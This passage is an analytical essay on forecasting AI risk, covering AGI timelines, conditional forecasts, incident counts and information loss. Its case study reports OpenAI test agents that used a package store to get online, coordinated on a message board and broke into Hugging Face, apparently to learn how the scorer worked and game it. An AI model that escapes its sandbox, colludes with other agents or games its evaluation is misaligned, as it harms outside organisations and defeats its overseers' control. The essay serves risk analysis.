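The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its standing panel's views in April and May 2026 on the arrival of AGI. Under FRI's demanding definition, a commercial AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

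The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they did, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

If one forecaster held both of the experts' median views, the overall chance of AGI would be 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. It would reach 50 percent when the conditional chance reached 62.5 percent, around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. A reader who sees only "2050", however, will probably take it to mean a 50 percent chance of AGI by that year.

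Multiplying a panel's median probability for a condition by its median conditional forecast can misstate its median overall forecast, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60, 80 and 95 percent, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 50, 40 and 90 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the panellists' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30, 32 and 86 percent, with a median of 32 percent. Multiplying each person's answers before taking the median avoids this error.

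Another answer in the same survey suggests that the experts may underestimate the pace of AI. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. One benchmark is weak evidence about 2050, but this one gives little reason to trust the panel's forecasts of how fast AI will progress.

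### Supposing that nothing slows development

The AI Futures Project instead assumes in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It leaves out deliberate slowdowns, whereas FRI's 2050 allows for wars, regulation and chip shortages, provided that AGI still arrives by 2100. To turn a full-speed forecast into an unconditional one, a reader needs the probability of full speed and a second forecast for the case where something slows development.

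Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks, assumed no slowdown by governments or companies and no catastrophe. Its forecasts for artificial superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, ranged from 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2039. That is eleven years earlier than the FRI experts' median for AGI, even though superintelligence requires greater capability. The assumption of no slowdown could explain part of the gap, but how much is unclear from the dates alone because the two groups also used different definitions and asked different people.

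### Growth and jobs under three scenarios

FRI has also applied the method to the American economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average.

The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In the slow scenario, it can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and robots can work in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate scenario 47.4 percent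 and the rapid scenario 14.0 percent.

Participants forecast each outcome overall and under each scenario. The table shows the economists' median forecasts for 2050. The growth figures for the slow and moderate scenarios come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The moderate-scenario figure for labour force participation, the share of adults who have or want a job, comes from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

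| Outcome | Recent figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 | $93,175 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% |

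Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected growth below the 4.06 percent the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Their most common reason was that companies take decades to absorb a new technology. The AI experts expected 5.3 percent. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have anchored on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question.

The law of total probability provides a rough check on these answers. Weighting the economists' scenario forecasts for participation by the scenarios' probabilities gives 57.6 percent, but their overall forecast was 58.3 percent. The gap does not show that any economist made a mistake, because the weighted average of the scenario medians need not equal the median overall forecast, even if each economist's forecasts are consistent. For growth up to 2030, the scenario medians of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent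 have a weighted average of 2.5 percent, the same as the overall forecast.

Knowing the scenario would not help the economists much. Karger and colleagues found that differences between scenarios accounted for only 5.1 percent of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Learning that AI progress had been slow or moderate would reduce the standard deviation from 1.49 to 1.36 percentage points, but learning that it had been rapid would raise it to 1.98.

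Most of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists differ mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive. However, the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about the pace of AI as disagreement about economics. Two economists could also have different AI capabilities in mind for the "rapid" scenario.

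### Finding conditions that matter

A forecaster could suppose many scenarios, but most would barely change the forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find the scenarios that would change it more. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in world population below 5,000.

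The interviewees then named events that would substantially change the probability of extinction, usually one for each of three future years. Each event had to be at least 10 percent likely, in some cases given the event before it. The events formed a conditional tree, in which each branching point is an event and each branch leads to an updated probability. Question writers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions with precise terms.

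Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The team used these quick answers, together with ratings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. Their original estimate of extinction and the law of total probability then determine the chance of extinction if the event does not happen:

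P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C))

Here C is the event and U is extinction. The study scored each question by how much its answer was expected to change the forecaster's mind, as a percentage of the largest possible change (a version of what information theorists call mutual information). A score of 100 percent would mean that the answer settled whether extinction would happen.

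By comparison, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that companies let AI make large payments without human approval, as in the earlier example. If the chance of the illustrative crisis is 30 percent when they do and 10 percent when they don't, a question about the payments would score about 7 percent. An event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen scores close to zero.

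| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or free movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy a power-seeking AI | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
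| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Forecasting platforms | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on whether a computer will pass a Turing test | Forecasting platforms | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison scored higher than all ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later years they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

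The comparison favours the interviews, because quick ratings from the same eight superforecasters had helped to select most of the 13 questions, while the others were chosen for their popularity. The quick ratings were also not very reliable. They had eliminated the question about large-scale deaths, which came top after the team restored it for a later survey. In a separate survey of 11 concerned experts, the second most informative question about 2030 was one the team had picked at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings. With so few respondents, one person with a strong opinion can also push a question up the ranking.

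The experts began with an average probability of extinction of 16.8 percent, and the superforecasters with 0.25 percent. Both groups ranked the question about lost money, votes or movement first for 2030. But even the top question in the table would remove only about 6 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of work, and suggest shorter interviews with only one or two questions written from each.

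### Vague conditions

The rapid scenario in the economic study includes AI that writes a prize-winning novel and robots that fix the plumbing while they wash the dishes. By 2030, AI might well be able to write the novel while robots still can't fix the plumbing. The study therefore uses a hypothetical panel of experts, who choose the best-fitting scenario at the end of 2030. This makes the condition easier to resolve, but the 14 percent is then the chance that the panel chooses "rapid". The three options also don't cover progress slower than the slow scenario, so a forecaster who expects that still has to choose "slow".

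In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel what share of panellists would choose each scenario, and the average expert answered 22.3 percent for "rapid". This is a forecast of vote share, not a 22.3 percent chance of rapid progress. Someone certain that 22 percent of panellists would choose "rapid" would also be certain that it would not be the most common choice. FRI revised its report on the panel after readers pointed out an error involving this kind of question. The economic study instead asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice.

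Numerical thresholds are a stricter fix. The conditional trees study defined what it would mean for AI to deprive people of money, votes or movement. AI systems would meet the definition, for example, if they froze assets belonging to at least 1 percent of a country's population for more than a year, or kept at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Anyone can apply these thresholds, but they would exclude a freeze affecting 0.9 percent of the population, which an interviewee might have found just as alarming.

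### Conditions that fail

In 2026, Sentinel gave a 39 percent chance that the United States would put more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July. It forecast that hostilities would end around 12 August if that happened and around 30 May if it didn't. Only one of those dates could be scored, because the condition for the other was not met.

Cancelling a forecast whose condition fails is fair, because it gives nobody a reason to misstate a conditional probability. But it also means that forecasts for unlikely scenarios are rarely scored. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, so by their estimate there is an 86 percent chance that nobody can ever score their forecasts for it, which matter most for planning. A forecaster would need about seven independent conditions, each that unlikely, to expect one to hold.

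One fix is to forecast every combination of condition and outcome. In the payments example, the chances are 12 percent for both unapproved payments and a crisis, 28 percent for unapproved payments alone, 6 percent for a crisis alone and 54 percent for neither. One of the four must happen, so the forecast can always be scored. But the score mixes skill at predicting what companies will do with skill at predicting the consequences.

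McCaslin and colleagues propose a different check, which is to ask the forecasters about extinction again when the questions begin to resolve in 2030 and see whether their views have changed as they said they would. This would test, without waiting until 2100, whether people can predict how their own views will change, but it wouldn't show whether the new views were right.

### Answers that contradict each other

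An overall forecast must lie between the lowest and highest of the scenario forecasts. Someone who expects growth of 2, 3 and 4 percent in the three scenarios cannot consistently expect 5 percent overall. Karger and colleagues described such problems to the economists, AI experts and superforecasters and let them revise their answers, but did not contact the public. They then dropped the forecasts that still broke the rule, which removed five of the 69 economists and 140 of the 401 members of the public from the growth results.

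The corrections changed the medians only slightly. For example, the economists' median forecast for growth to 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5 to 3.3 percent. Forecasts can pass the checks and still be inconsistent. One check compares the overall forecast with the weighted average of the scenario forecasts, but as printed in the paper, it lets the two differ by up to five times the overall forecast. Someone who expected 2.5 percent growth overall would pass even if their scenario forecasts averaged 14 percent.

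Conditional forecasts can also contradict an overall forecast in a subtler way, through their spread. Suppose an economist gives growth a standard deviation of 1 point overall, but gives the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance and a standard deviation of 3 points. The rapid scenario alone then contributes 0.2 × 3², or 1.8, to an overall variance of only 1, and the other scenarios cannot reduce that contribution. Depending on the outcome and year, between 11 and 21 percent of the distributions that the team fitted to the economists' answers had this problem, although the fitting may be partly responsible.

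If C is a scenario and U is the event being forecast, P(C) × P(U | C) can't exceed P(U). A forecaster who puts extinction at 1 percent and a warning event at 20 percent can't consistently put extinction above 5 percent if the warning event happens. The conditional trees survey checked this automatically and prompted people to revise forecasts that broke the rule.

### "Given that it happens" and "if we make it happen"

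A conditional forecast describes what to expect on learning that something has happened. A government deciding whether to cause or prevent it needs to know what difference that would make, and the two can differ greatly.

In the payments example, the crisis is 20 percentage points more likely if companies let AI make large payments without approval. Suppose, however, that fierce competition makes companies more likely both to drop the approvals and to cut corners elsewhere. Competition is equally likely to be fierce or mild, and the chance that companies drop approvals is 70 percent if it is fierce and 10 percent if it is mild.

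| Competition | Chance of a crisis without approvals | Chance of a crisis with approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Fierce | 33% | 28% |
| Mild | 9% | 4% |

These figures reproduce the original 30 and 10 percent. But a law that required approvals would lower the chance of a crisis by only 5 points, whatever the level of competition. The other 15 points of the 20-point gap arise because dropped approvals are a sign of fierce competition, which the law would not change.

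The difference between conditional economic forecasts can also be mistaken for the effect of AI. Economists forecast that labor force participation in 2050 will be 4.2 percentage points lower if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Karger and colleagues apply that gap to about 270 million people to estimate that AI would eliminate roughly 10 million jobs. They caution in a footnote that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect.

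McCaslin and colleagues did not ask whether the links in their trees were causal. The experts put the probability of extinction at about 1.9 times their original estimate if AI systems deprived many people of money, votes or movement. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summarized the study online, a reader asked why such an event wouldn't frighten governments into reducing the danger. FRI replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not expect society to respond well to this kind of event. In another FRI study, a largely overlapping group had lowered its estimate of the danger if AI caused escalating deaths or damage. An event can therefore be evidence that AI is more dangerous and still make people safer by provoking a response, and a single conditional probability combines the two effects.

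One remedy is to hold the common cause fixed by asking for separate forecasts under fierce and mild competition. Another is to specify why the condition holds. If a court struck down all approval rules on a technicality, forecasters could infer little about competition from the lack of approvals. When a decision-maker can assign the condition at random, for example by requiring approvals in a random half of a set of similar markets, comparing the two halves gives the effect directly. This method cannot be used for conditions that nobody can randomize, such as the arrival of AGI.

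Karger and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the effects of six policies, setting aside the circumstances in which a government might adopt them. The economists' median estimate was that a federal programme to speed up AI, costing about 0.4 percent of national output a year, would add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth overall, but 0.2 points in the rapid scenario. One economist expected the programme to work by making rapid progress more likely. An estimate that already assumes rapid progress leaves out that benefit, so a conditional forecast can understate the effect of a policy that makes its scenario more likely.

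### The chance of the condition itself

A conditional forecast does not include the probability of its condition, which is often the event that people first asked about. An official who wants to know whether an AI crisis is coming cannot find out from a forecast of how much regulation would follow one. Sentinel's median of 2039 assumes that no catastrophe happens first, so it does not help someone worried about a catastrophe. FRI's panel did forecast its condition, at 80 percent, and a reader needs that figure to convert the median year of 2050 into a 40 percent chance by 2050.

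Omitting the scenario's probability can matter more than any error in the conditional forecasts. In the payments example, the overall chance of a crisis is 12 percent if unapproved payments are 10 percent likely, and 28 percent if they are 90 percent likely.

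## Measuring what each reformulation throws away

A reader can often recover what a conditional forecast leaves out by asking for one number, the probability of the condition. Other reformulations lose details that are harder to list. Statisticians can show exactly when a summary loses no information, and information theory has a unit for the loss in all other cases.

### When a count loses nothing

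A summary of some data is sufficient for an unknown quantity if the rest of the data adds no information about that quantity. In a Poisson process with a constant rate, the total count is sufficient for the rate.

The proof takes two steps. If n incidents happen at times t₁, t₂, …, t_n in a period of length T, the probability density of that exact sequence has a factor λ for each incident and a factor exp(−λT) for the absence of any others:

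λ^n × exp(−λT)

The chance of n incidents, whatever their times, is exp(−λT) × (λT)^n/n!. Dividing the density by this chance gives the density of the times for a given count:

n!/T^n

The rate has cancelled out, so for a given count, each incident is independently and equally likely to fall at any moment in the period, whether the rate is high or low. Four incidents in the first week of January are therefore the same evidence about λ as four spread over the year. Richardson could estimate 0.69 wars a year from just the count of 299 outbreaks in 432 years, and the dates would not have improved the estimate if the rate had been constant.

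Four incidents in one week should make a forecaster doubt that the rate is constant, but the annual total doesn't show that the incidents were clustered.

### Changing rates and chains of incidents

When the rate grows as exp(a + bt), the probability of the incident times depends only on their count n and their sum, so a sufficient summary must include both. These correspond to the two totals that the Poisson regression on the AIID's annual counts had to match.

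A record of 12 incidents in two years shows how much the dates can matter. If six happened in each year, the growth curve gives six for the third year. If two happened in the first year and ten in the second, it gives 50.

The count also stops being sufficient when one incident makes others more likely. An attack might inspire imitators, or a stolen password might open the way to further thefts. Statisticians call this a self-exciting process. The statistician Alan Hawkes described the standard version in 1971, and seismologists use relatives of it for aftershocks. The rate at time t is

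λ(t) = μ + the sum of ηβ × exp(−β(t − t_i)) over all past incidents

Here μ is the background rate, η is the average number of further incidents each incident directly triggers, and β controls how fast the effect fades. If η is below 1, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − η).

With 100 background incidents a year and η = 0.5, the long-run rate is 200 a year. If the triggered incidents follow quickly, the annual total has a standard deviation of about 28. A forecaster who saw the long-run rate and assumed independence would expect a standard deviation of about 14.

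The current danger also depends on how recent the incidents are. If the background rate is two incidents a month, η is still 0.5, and triggered incidents come after an average delay of ten days, then the rate ten days after a burst of ten incidents is nearly four times the background rate. Half a year after the burst, it is back to normal.

Self-excitation even changes the answer to the event question. If earlier crises trigger half of all crises, a long-run rate of 0.04 a year consists of a background rate of 0.02 and a rate of 0.02 for triggered crises. Starting from a quiet period, the chance of at least one crisis in five years is then 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5 percent, instead of the 18 percent implied by a constant rate of 0.04. The long-run average is the same, but the crises come in clusters.

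### Information in bits

Sufficiency is all or nothing, so it cannot show whether an insufficient count is nearly as good as the full record or almost worthless. Mutual information can. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An event with a 50 percent chance has an entropy of one bit, and an event whose outcome is certain has zero. The mutual information between an event and a piece of evidence is how much the evidence lowers the event's entropy on average. The conditional trees study scored its questions with a version of this measure.

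Suppose a crisis has a 20 percent chance of happening, which gives an entropy of 0.722 bits, and next year's incident count is equally likely to be high or low. A high count would raise the chance to 24 percent (0.795 bits), and a low count would lower it to 16 percent (0.634 bits). The average entropy after learning the count is 0.715 bits, so the count removes only 0.007 bits on average, or about 1 percent of the uncertainty.

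No clever treatment of the count can raise that figure. The data-processing inequality states that if someone computes a summary Y from data X, then Y has at most as much information about an event E as X does:

I(E; Y) ≤ I(E; X)

The difference between the two sides is I(E; X | Y), the information about E that we lose by replacing X with its summary Y. It is zero when Y is sufficient for E.

The full record in the example might also show whether a shared model had come close to a very large failure. Let this happen one year in five, independently of the count, with these chances of a crisis:

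| Incident count | With a near miss | Without a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| High | 56% | 16% |
| Low | 48% | 8% |

These still average 24 and 16 percent across the rows. The count and the near miss together remove 0.108 bits, so a forecaster who keeps only the count loses about 93 percent of the available information.

The loss depends on the event being forecast. The count removes 1 percent of the uncertainty about a crisis but all of the uncertainty about how many incidents the database will list. The inequality also holds for an ideal reader, who can use everything in the reports. A tired analyst facing thousands of reports may forecast better from a good summary, but only because they could not use all of that information.

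### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone without internet access, but let them install programs from a package store called Artifactory.

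Agents had been misusing that store for two months. In May, some agents that could not finish their training tasks left notes there for one another. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to get online. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. The agents' activity made the store unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

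The next day, agents began getting online through a different flaw. On 11 July they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to administering several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

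*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents were trying to do. The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

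Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check.

The figures for agents and messages are based on a copy of the board. The account of motives is less certain because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

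The message board looks like a self-exciting process. One agent asked for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. Activity peaked on 11 July. Part of the growth came from further batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, which raised the background rate. But Globaia's *Already Happening*, a collection of AI incidents, reports that among agents already on the board when the attack began, participation rose from about a fifth to over 90 percent within hours. New arrivals cannot explain that rise, so the agents were probably influencing one another.

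### One ID and its consequences

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) covers the intrusion with a single ID and 12 reports, so it adds one to the annual count. The number would have been much higher if the unit were agents, of which about 700 took part, or logged events, of which Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000.

Anthropic's models also broke into real companies during tests, and the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists those intrusions under three IDs, 1627 to 1629. The split is reasonable because each intrusion involved a different model and target. OpenAI's agents also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account at another company to store stolen credentials, but the database includes those intrusions in incident 1604. The counts of three for Anthropic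 and one for OpenAI therefore don't show which episode was larger.

The OECD AI Incidents Monitor also treats the episode as an incident. Its entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), lists economic or property harm and reputational harm. The entry's AI-generated summary describes "an autonomous AI agent", which omits the most unusual feature of the attack, the involvement of more than one agent.

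Neither record includes the detail about the cause that METR now recommends. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

OpenAI responded on 25 July by stopping all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage, and of models derived from it. In August, Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the company was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI also notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized actions by its models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, a Russian-language report that draws on Reuters.

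OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models again in September, this time because a model got out of its closed environment on 20 September, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access, a policy that Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* traces back to the July intrusion. A forecaster measuring the effect of the July attack would have to separate it from the effect of the September escape, and a count of incidents or pauses would not help.

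### What a forecaster could have said in June

The hackathon team's model gave a median of 438 recorded incidents for 2026. Even if the count were purely Poisson, it would typically vary by about 21, so one more ID would not be noticeable. A narrower count would have been somewhat better. Atherton placed ID 1604 in a group of 11 about AI agents and cybersecurity. Forecasting that group's count would at least have addressed the right kind of danger, though it would not have singled out OpenAI or Hugging Face.

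A severity distribution would have been no more specific. The intrusion also adds no data point to it afterwards, because neither database entry gives a loss in dollars.

The severity distribution records the size of a loss, which the count omits. In October 2026, for example, hackers took about 6.3 billion dollars from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported on 30 October that there was no evidence of AI use. Four days later, The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reported the company's finding that the attackers had used one of its own AI tools to reach two engineers' wallets. The AIID now lists the theft as incident 1817, which adds one to the count, just as incident 1604 does.

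The theft may be the first AI incident as large as the illustrative crisis, although it came before the five-year window opens. About 3 billion dollars had been frozen by 30 October, but the rest would still exceed the threshold. It is harder to say whether AI caused the loss, because the attackers also used fake job interviews and malicious software. Counting the theft as an AI incident would raise the hazard rate. With a start date of 2023, the time-invariant rule's five-year chance would go from 56 to 80 percent.

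For the July intrusion, a forecaster could have asked how often AI agents under test break into another organization. With no known cases from the start of 2023 to the end of June 2026, the same rule gives a 22 percent chance of one within a year and 2 percent within a month. Most of each estimate comes from the rule's starting assumption. By the end of July, the yearly chance rises to 39 percent with one event, or to 71 percent if Anthropic's three intrusions count as three more events.

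The apparently uneventful period also included a near miss. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI project found six exposed Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, and used them to create a repository on the site. A hazard estimate that treated June as the end of three and a half uneventful years would have left this out, because outsiders had not heard of it.

Base rates would have helped with the broader question of whether Hugging Face would be breached, since hackers often breach technology companies. But the usual reference classes of criminals and spies would have led forecasters to expect the wrong attacker. Forecasters now have a closer class in the AIID, which lists at least six incident IDs in which models under cybersecurity evaluation acted on real outside systems. These incidents come from tests by only four organizations, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's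 AI Security Institute. A base rate per ID would therefore differ from one per organization, and cases from the same few months may share causes.

Extrapolating from tests of single agents would probably have done worst. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000 and each, tested alone, had a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking an outside company. The expected number of attackers would be 0.2, with an 18 percent chance of at least one. Seven hundred attackers would be almost impossible. The calculation fails because an agent's behaviour depended on what it read on the board. The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, so the observed share of attackers can't be used to estimate the rate among ordinary users.

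The most useful forecast in June would have been conditional. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might have given a 30 percent chance that agents would attack an outside company within weeks if they could share messages and get online, and a 0.1 percent chance otherwise. If that condition had a 10 percent chance of being true, the overall chance of an attack was about 3 percent. An internal team at OpenAI had seen both the messages and some forbidden internet access around 26 May, so anyone who knew this should have given a probability closer to 30 percent than to 3 percent.

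Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Hindsight deserves some caution here, because OpenAI closed the routes it knew about in early July and the agents found another within days.

A conditional forecast could also have covered the aftermath, such as how long a developer would suspend training if its agents broke into another company. Anyone could score such a forecast after the July intrusion. The other reformulations do not cover what OpenAI did next unless a forecaster adds a separate question about it.

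### What each recasting keeps and loses

By the data-processing inequality, a forecaster cannot recover lost information by analyzing the summary further. That information has to come from the original record, another forecast or an assumption.

| Recasting | What it keeps | What it loses | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual count | Number of recorded incidents | Timing within the year, identity, cause, severity, dependence | Incident dates and a self-exciting model for timing and dependence; a severity distribution; separate counts by developer and cause |
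| Severity distribution | Share of incidents above each size | Timing, identity, cause, dependence | A rate of incidents; separate curves for each cause; an assumption about how often incidents share a cause |
| Hazard rate | Chance of a defined event over time | Identity, cause, severity beyond the threshold, near misses, effects of earlier events | Separate hazards for each cause; a severity distribution above the threshold; an assumption about how near misses and earlier events change the hazard |
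| Base rate | Frequency of the outcome in similar cases | Identity and cause in the present case, recent changes, dependence between cases | An adjustment for each known difference; some weight on the possibility that no class fits |
| Extrapolation from test queries | Identity of the model, rate of a behaviour per query | Timing, severity, dependence between agents, causes absent from the test | A forecast of use; the chance that a bad answer leads to a loss; tests in which many agents interact |
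| Conditional forecast | Expected outcome if the scenario holds | Chance of the condition, whether the condition causes the outcome | A forecast of the condition; a second forecast for the case where it fails; an estimate of what would happen if someone brought the condition about |
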